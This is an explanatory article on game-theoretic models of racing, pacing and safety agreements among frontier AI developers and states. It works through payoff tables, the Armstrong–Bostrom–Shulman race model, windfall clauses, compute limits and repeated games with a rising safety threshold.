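# Game-theoretic models of coordination and safety agreements among AI developers

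## Why agreements among AI developers are modelled as games

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Each decides for itself how fast to develop them, but the outcome for each company also depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race in the 2010s, and researchers have since used game theory to study when these companies could slow down together.

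The players in these models are usually developers, also called labs, which are companies that train frontier AI models. In some models the players are states instead. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible. Pacing means developing them slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and a pause is the extreme case, in which capability development stops. An agreement is a set of rules, binding or voluntary, that several developers or states accept.

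In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give the usual reasons why a company benefits from being first: it can win customers who then find it costly to switch, and it can secure hardware, data and researchers before they run short. Careful development uses time and money that could have gone into speed, so a company that expects its rivals to hurry has a reason to take less care. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that the advantage of being first is an assumption. In some markets latecomers do better by learning from the leader, which weakens the pressure to race.

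Losses work differently, because a bad enough failure would hurt every developer, whichever one caused it. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Heads of several American AI companies spoke in favour of slower AI development in September 2026, but no company controls what its rivals do, and one that slows down alone may fall behind. Rivals cannot easily solve this with a contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where cooperation would do good.

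### Two labs and one choice

A game consists of players, the actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to race or to pace, without seeing the other's choice. If both pace, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily on speed and neither has pulled ahead. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

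| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, if Lab B paces, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pacing.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, a US research organisation, and had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the story about prison sentences to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. The order of the payoffs creates the dilemma. A developer does best by racing alone, second best when both pace, third best when both race, and worst by pacing alone.

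The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both labs to race. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Vega-Redondo's textbook *Economics and the Theory of Games* treats an equilibrium as an agreement that both sides have reason to keep if each expects the other to keep it. On that reading, labs in a prisoner's dilemma can announce that they will pace themselves but cannot agree to do so, because each does better by breaking its word, whatever it expects the other to do.

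The table is close to how people argue about AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses almost the same payoffs (2 for joint racing) to set out the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as competent humans at every cognitive task. It then argues that the lone racer's payoff of 4 is too high. A lead may be hard to keep, since rivals can steal or copy models, and it may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect. If the lone racer's payoff drops to 3, racing is no longer better than restraint against a rival that holds back.

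### A disaster that both would share

The first table does not include the risk of a disaster. If any racing, by one lab or both, brings a 50 percent chance of a disaster that destroys both labs' payoffs, the lone racer's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2, and each lab's expected payoff from joint racing falls to 0.5. Joint pacing carries no risk and still gives each lab 3.

| | B paces | B races |
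|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A lab now does best to pace if its rival paces, but it still does best to race if its rival races, because holding back would not remove the danger of disaster that the rival has already created for both labs. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint pacing and joint racing. Game theorists call it the stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that global competition over AI looks more like this game than like a race.

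If the probability of disaster is *d*, a lone racer expects 4(1 − *d*), which falls below the 3 from joint pacing once *d* passes 25 percent. Under joint racing, each lab expects 1 − *d*, which is more than the lone pacer's 0 unless disaster is certain. A higher shared risk can therefore make joint pacing stable, but in this example it never removes the racing equilibrium.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division in a model of two countries. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If one country accelerates and the other keeps to its baseline speed, the slower one still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. Any acceleration costs both countries *c*. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A*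 − *B*) in expectation. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and a game with two equilibria if it is smaller.

When there are two equilibria, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Askell and colleagues express this expectation as *p*, the probability a company gives to its rival cooperating. In the second table, pacing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so a lab should pace if *p* is above one third. If the disaster risk falls from 50 to 30 percent, *p* must be above about 78 percent. In the first table, racing is worth 1 more than pacing at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust makes pacing the better choice. Talks, hotlines and public statements of intent might therefore help a lot in a stag hunt but hardly at all in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

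Researchers disagree about which of the two games developers are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may differ in capability and finds four possible situations. Which one arises depends mainly on how harmful a loss of control would be. One is a forced race, and another is a game of trust like the stag hunt. In the third, both states fear the loss so much that they pause without having to trust each other. The two-lab example could produce this only if a second racer added to the danger. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which cannot happen between identical labs.

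The subject matter alone does not determine which game applies either. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match a catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-player games. The 604 risks that involved several actors fitted three games each on average. The matching was inclusive by design, so the exact figure means little, but the result fits the arithmetic above. The payoffs determine the game, and people disagree about the payoffs. The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order once a disaster has a probability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on anything but the ordering of their numbers, which is sound advice only for a table without chance. If a lone racer stood to get 10 instead of 4, the risk would have to pass 70 percent, rather than 25, before pacing became the best response to the other developer's pacing.

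### The same game as a tree

An extensive-form game shows the order of moves and what each player knows, which a table leaves out. It is drawn as a tree that also includes chance events and final payoffs. The second game could be changed so that lab A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing.

```
A paces
   B paces   ->  3, 3
   B races   ->  chance:  1/2 disaster  0, 0
                          1/2 none      0, 4      expected  0, 2
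A races
   B paces   ->  chance:  1/2 disaster  0, 0
                          1/2 none      4, 0      expected  2, 0
   B races   ->  chance:  1/2 disaster  0, 0
                          1/2 none      1, 1      expected  0.5, 0.5
```

The points marked "chance" are chance nodes, where the outcome is drawn at random with stated probabilities rather than chosen by a player. The game reaches a chance node if either lab races, but not if both pace.

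Analysts solve a game tree by working backwards from the last move. If lab B sees that lab A has paced, B gets 3 by pacing and an expected 2 by racing, so it paces. If B sees that A has raced, it gets nothing by pacing and 0.5 by racing, so it races. A can predict both responses, so it is choosing between 3 for pacing and 0.5 for racing, and it paces. A needs to know B's payoffs to reason this way, but it doesn't need to trust B's goodwill.

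The payoffs in the first table do not produce this result. B gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if A holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if A races, so B races either way and A races too. Letting a rival see one's move helps only if the rival would rather match restraint than exploit it.

Backward solving also shows which threats are credible. A strategy in a tree is a plan that gives an action for every point at which the player might have to move. Suppose B announces that it will race whatever A does. If A believes this, A's best choice is to race. Neither lab then gains by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form an equilibrium. But B's threat to race even if A paces is not credible, because B would lose 1 by carrying it out. B's threat to race if A races is credible, because racing is then B's better choice.

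An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if every threat and promise in it would be worth carrying out when the time came. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), defines this exactly: the strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame starts at a point that every player can tell apart from all others, and it includes everything that can follow. The two-lab tree has three equilibria in which neither lab randomises. Only the one in which A paces and B copies whatever A did is subgame-perfect.

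If A's move is hidden, A still goes first, but B can no longer tell which of its two decision points it has reached. Those points form one information set, which Rasmusen (2009) defines in his lecture slides as the nodes that a player knows might be the actual one but cannot distinguish by direct observation. B has to take the same action at both, so it can no longer reward A for pacing. The only subgame left is the whole game, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria, and joint racing is an equilibrium again. This is why inspection and disclosure feature so heavily in models of agreements. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that, in a game that runs over time, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment.

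The tree with the observed move also assumes that A cannot take its move back. A commitment is a move that limits or changes a player's own later choices in a way others can rely on, so a lab that publicly slows down in January and speeds up in March has not made one. Rasmusen advises modellers to write a commitment into the tree as a separate, earlier move, which forces them to state which promises a player can bind itself to.

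### What a model of an agreement has to specify

An agreement changes the game tree, and a modeller has to decide where, starting with membership. Suppose a third lab stays outside and races, so that everyone faces the 50 percent risk whatever A and B do, and suppose for simplicity that it takes no business from them. Each member then gets 1.5 if both pace, 0.5 if both race, 2 if it races while the other paces, and 0 if it paces while the other races. These payoffs are half those in the first table, and A and B are back in a prisoner's dilemma because their pacing can no longer remove the shared risk that had restrained them.

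The modeller must also specify which actions the rules allow. Felstead lists forms of cooperation that range from joint safety tests and incident reports to a pause once a system crosses a safety threshold, and each gives the labs a different set of actions. The labels "race" and "pace" simplify what is really a scale. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, which leaves its rivals with no clear breach to respond to.

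The information sets represent what each party can observe, and the branches after a breach represent its consequences. In the first table, a lab gains exactly 1 by breaking a pacing agreement, whether or not its rival complies. A penalty deters the breach if its size multiplied by the probability of detection is more than 1. A fine of 5 is therefore enough if inspectors catch one breach in four, but not if they catch one in ten. The threat of the fine must also be credible, so someone has to be willing to impose it after a breach is detected.

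The last input to the model is how much the rule lowers the risk from racing, which enters at the chance nodes. Lowering that risk can make disaster more likely if it leads labs to race. Suppose a testing rule cuts the risk from 50 to 20 percent. If the labs were already racing, the rule makes everyone safer. But a lone racer now expects 3.2, more than the 3 from joint pacing, so two labs that were pacing would start to race, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 20 percent. Whether the rule helps depends on which equilibrium the labs were in and on the size of the risk reduction, which nobody has measured well.

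### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show what follows from a set of payoffs and probabilities, and how much those can change before the conclusion changes, but they cannot show that the payoffs are right. Simulations of many developers that copy successful strategies can show which kinds of conduct spread and which die out, under an assumed rule for copying.

Experiments can test whether players behave as the theory predicts by observing their choices instead of assuming them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated race in which unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round but builds up a risk of losing everything. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game. However, a volunteer playing for a small prize is in a different position from a company's board.

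The record of real pledges shows what developers have been willing to promise and whether they kept their promises, but rarely what they would have done without the pledge. Tests on trained models are most directly relevant to the chance nodes, since they can measure whether a safety rule changes how an AI system behaves. Such a measurement is still far from an estimate of the probability of a disaster.

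## One-shot models of the trade-off between speed and safety

The two-lab games above gave each lab only two options, each with a fixed risk. In most of the models in this section, the risk depends on how careful or how fast the developers choose to be. Each developer still chooses only once, without seeing the others' choices.

### Why a lab cuts safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later papers extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

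A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ sets how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

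Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and would now face an extra risk of ε if it won. Teams therefore benefit from lowering safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, they do not benefit from lowering it at all.

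With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither team gains from cutting safety, because both cut it equally and each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team may not know its own capability, because it can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. They also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

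A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. But the most capable team always wins in this version, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak.

If all capabilities are public, the race depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to overtake if losing is worth at least as much, which holds when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety level to Δ/*e*, or to full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster to keep its rival from overtaking.

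The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, because two teams are close in capability more often than both are weak. At lower enmity the order can reverse, because a modest lead is then enough to make the trailing team give up.

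*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It models a contest between two states in which the weaker one can win by luck. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger state becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

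In the model, public information makes the race riskier than private information only if decisiveness is high. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, the ranking reverses at about *m* = 6. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut safety if a tiny lead decides the race, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. The benefit of public information remains, because states that know they are far apart in capability compete less. At every value of *m*, the race is at least as safe when no state knows any capabilities, even its own, as it is under private information.

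Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case where each side's capability is private with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not show, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but one can usually find a case to fit each cell of a two-by-two table, and the researchers concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. This leaves open whether AI labs should publish how far along they are. The answer would not apply to inspections of whether a lab is keeping an agreement, because those reveal the lab's conduct, not its capability.

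### Sharing the winnings

Enmity is the one term in the race model that developers could change by contract. Under a windfall clause, they promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and *d* measures how bad a developer finds the donation, on a scale where keeping the prize is 0 and disaster is 1. The donation narrows the gap between winning and losing, so developers behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

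For the leader above, with a lead of 0.2, *e* = 1 and an initial safety level of 0.2, a pledge of 87 percent of the prize lowers effective enmity to 0.2 if *d* is 0.4. Full safety is then the leader's best choice. The leader gives most of the prize away, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65 because it no longer has an 80 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The loser's payoff rises from 0 to about 0.52. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they often still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who is ahead.

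The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm cannot benefit from the others' promises without making its own. Enforcing payment is harder. The model assumes that the winner pays, but a firm that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

### More firms and more compute

Adding teams to Armstrong's model raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a lot, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

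In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the probability of catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

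In their model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It would also make their calls for regulation credible, since a rule that slows every firm would ease the pressure on each to keep up.

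Limits on compute, the chips and data centres that AI development runs on, have mixed effects in this model. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk once AGI arrives reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside capability work. A compute cap in a concentrated industry might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda also favours a public project that puts safety first, which could make private firms more cautious.

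### When restraint pays without an agreement

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues and the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues both have two players, but they differ on how bad a catastrophe must be before a state holds back out of self-interest. The difference comes from one assumption about who causes the danger.

In the RAND model, both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, so a country gains nothing by holding back when its rival accelerates, however large *c* is. Holding back is better only if the rival also holds back and *c* exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone.

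Returns from ordinary AI products can relax that second condition. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one speed permanently and earn returns in every period before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given period, a country with an advantage of 9 from accelerating alone, after subtracting *c*, would still prefer joint restraint if it earned just over 1 more per period that way than by accelerating alone.

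In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk of catastrophe depends on which state wins. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has none. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. Each state prefers to match a rival's pause once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and to pause even if the rival races once *C* exceeds about 8.9. More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

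A gap in capability makes restraint harder for the state that is behind. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both states behave alike, the leader pauses unconditionally once *C* exceeds about 3, but the laggard does so only once *C* exceeds about 15.

In the model, oddly, a state can pause and still win, and the unconditional pause depends on this. With equal capabilities and low uncertainty, a pausing state has about an 18 percent chance of beating a racing rival, and if it wins, its caution prevents the catastrophe. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, a state would never gain by pausing alone, whatever the value of *C*, and the result would match RAND's. The model therefore supports the idea that extreme danger can make states develop carefully without trusting each other, but it gives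 much weaker support for the idea that danger can make them stop.

### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Thresholds of this kind show whether developers race but not how fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that speed. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets 5 percent of the compute, and the rest serves customers.

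A lab's payoff is the product of three terms:

exp(−average *H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*)

The first term is the probability that no catastrophe happens. Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that none has happened yet, and *H* is the total hazard from one lab's development path over the takeoff period. The model averages *H* over all labs because a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff. The second term discounts the payoff by *r* = 0.25 percent for each month until the lab's arrival date *T*. In the third term, *B* is what a surviving lab is worth whether or not it wins the commercial prize Π, and *p* is its probability of winning that prize.

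A lab that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

Delaying capability gains reduces the hazard because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime, but a longer takeoff also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In his calibration, *V* is positive and rises with the share of compute that goes to research.

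Consider a lab that could arrive one month later. Its own path accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the delay gains it *V*/*N*. It loses *r* through discounting. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying through by *N*, the lab accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule, which sets one limit for every lab, changes both sides of this calculation. All labs are delayed equally, so no lab's odds of winning the prize change, and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The industry as a whole accepts the month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

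With three labs and π = 0.5, the hurdle for a racing lab is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the 0.25 percent hurdle under a common rule. Of the 8.3 percent, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the hazard it imposes on the others, and 0.25 from discounting.

### The three-lab numbers

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
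|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Most of the values in the first row are inputs to the model. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs are judgments about a scenario, taken from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The same example gives a 40 percent risk under a strict safety regime, and Gan uses that figure to infer how much safety research helps. He also imposes the 50 percent research share and then solves for the κ that makes three labs choose it. The model therefore shows how strong the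 contest must be if labs race at this speed, and how far a common rule would slow them, but it does not predict that they will race at this speed.

The 69-month figure also needs care because the model assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs do with it. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the compute a lab had at the start. Labs that had almost stopped capability research for nearly six years might not keep buying chips at that rate. A 12-month limit on delay is closer to proposals that a government might adopt, and it leaves the risk at 47 percent.

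If the full-speed catastrophe probability is 25 percent instead of 75, racing still does considerable harm, but the gap between racing and a common rule narrows. A common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Below a full-speed probability of about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails because discounting and ignored hazard alone push labs past the 50 percent share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent, but they asked a different question, since his figure assumes a full-speed takeoff.

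The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule in the case with lower hazard. In the baseline, removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap if done first, but only 39 percent if each lab already has to count all the hazard it creates. The two causes multiply each other, so neither figure is the true share. Averaging over the two orders gives 65 percent in the baseline and 44 percent in the case with lower hazard.

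Requiring more safety work without limiting speed has a limited effect on risk. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase their research share to 75 percent, the most that the remaining compute allows, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. A similar response by labs offsets gains from more productive safety research. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

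### One lab slows down, or every lab publishes

If only one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, which lengthens their takeoff from 18 to about 20 months. The catastrophe probability falls to 57 percent. This reduction is only 27 percent of what a rule binding all three labs achieves. Most of it comes from the restrained lab's own smaller contribution to the hazard. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the formula for industry hazard would still have given a probability of about 61 percent.

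In the more hopeful model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one firm slows slightly depends on the prize. They slow down too if Π/*B* is larger than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. Both quantities equal 3 in his baseline, which puts it exactly on the boundary, so the case for leading by example depends on a ratio that he assumed.

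Complete openness would work much better in theory. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all labs would share one frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a lab would weigh the two as the industry does. The hurdle would fall to *r*, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on speed.

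In Armstrong's model, by contrast, two equally capable teams that know they are equal cut safety to zero, because either can still pull ahead by cutting corners. Under full publication, a lead disappears as soon as it arises. Real publication would fall short of this, because a delay before release restores a head start and labs can keep part of their research private. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. Publishing how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect, because it shares no capability.

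### What a single choice leaves out

At the common rule's slow pace, cheating is attractive. A lab that arrived a month before its rivals would raise its payoff by about 2.75 percent through earlier profits and better odds, while the extra hazard would lower it by about 0.08 percent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to that pace would not hold. In this calculation, though, the other labs stay at 0.06 percent to the end, even as the cheater pulls away. Real competitors might notice after a few months and speed up. The cheater would then have a shorter head start and face a more dangerous race, and expecting this might deter it.

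A one-shot game cannot represent that deterrent, because each lab makes its only choice before it can react to what the others do. A modeller can still subtract an expected fine from the payoff to racing. But the size of that fine depends on how soon inspectors would find a secret training run and whether the other labs could still catch up by then, and a one-shot game cannot determine either because it does not model time.

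## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other over time

Two labs that play the same game repeatedly can restrain each other without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 3 per round if both pace and 1 if both race, and a lab that races alone gets 4. Suppose each lab plans to pace until the other races, and then to race in every later round, a plan known as a grim trigger. A lab that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every round after it. If δ is today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain of 1 whenever δ is above one third.

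Slow detection weakens the threat. If the other lab notices only after *k* rounds, the cheater earns a payoff of 4 in each of those rounds, and restraint holds only if δ^*k* is at least one third. At δ = 0.9, the longest delay that meets this condition is 10 rounds.

If both labs know which round is the last, the threat of punishment can't stop them from racing. No punishment can follow the last round, so both labs race in it. Because they will race then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race that one lab can win permanently has something like a last round, and researchers disagree about whether AI development is such a race.

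### A race against a rising safety threshold

In a repeated game, every round starts afresh, but real labs build on what they already have, so a lead gained by cheating can last. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let capability build up. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

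There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster arrives at hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. The follower's capability does not affect the risk. An AI model already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. The hazard rate can grow with the distance above the threshold, but a constant rate makes the arithmetic simplest.

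A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), so its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance. They discount the future at rate *r* and care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

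If both firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, and a stream of profits that starts at 1 is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ works like extra discounting, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ). With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Lone racer, if its rival always paces | Which can last |
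|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Pacing |

The outcome changes at λ = 0.5 and at λ = 1. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the net growth each firm loses in a joint slowdown. A firm that drops from full speed to *g* loses (1 − *g*)α = 1 of growth from its own progress but regains (1 − *g*)β = 0.5 because its rival slows down too. The slowdown removes the hazard, but if the hazard is smaller than the net loss of 0.5, no promise to pace can last. A firm that races forever gets at least the joint-racing payoff, because the frontier cannot move faster than it does when both firms race, and a slower rival only raises the firm's profits. At λ = 0.3 that minimum payoff is 0.435, while pacing yields 0.4.

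The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is what a firm loses by slowing down alone. A leader whose rival keeps racing gives up the full 1 and gets nothing back, but it still slows down if the hazard is above 1, at least until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger this way, because the rival's progress alone would keep pushing the frontier up. But if it pauses, the rival becomes the leader and then has its own reason to wait for safety. Each firm can rely on the other's fear of disaster, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at λ = 1.2.

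Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt that unfolds over time. At λ = 0.7 both would rather pace, but a leader that slows down against a determined racer saves 0.7 and loses 1. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a similar case where the hazard rises with distance and racing is worth as much as under a constant hazard of 0.9. A leader that waits at the threshold until its rival catches up, and then has to race after all, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

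### What moves the cutoffs

When safety progress is faster, firms give up less growth by pacing, so the cutoffs are lower. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at λ = 0.3, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium at λ = 0.7. If *g* falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and pacing fails at λ = 0.7. The results depend heavily on the speed of safety progress, which the model takes as given and nobody has measured.

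Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance. Racing firms then face the greatest danger later, and patient firms give later losses more weight.

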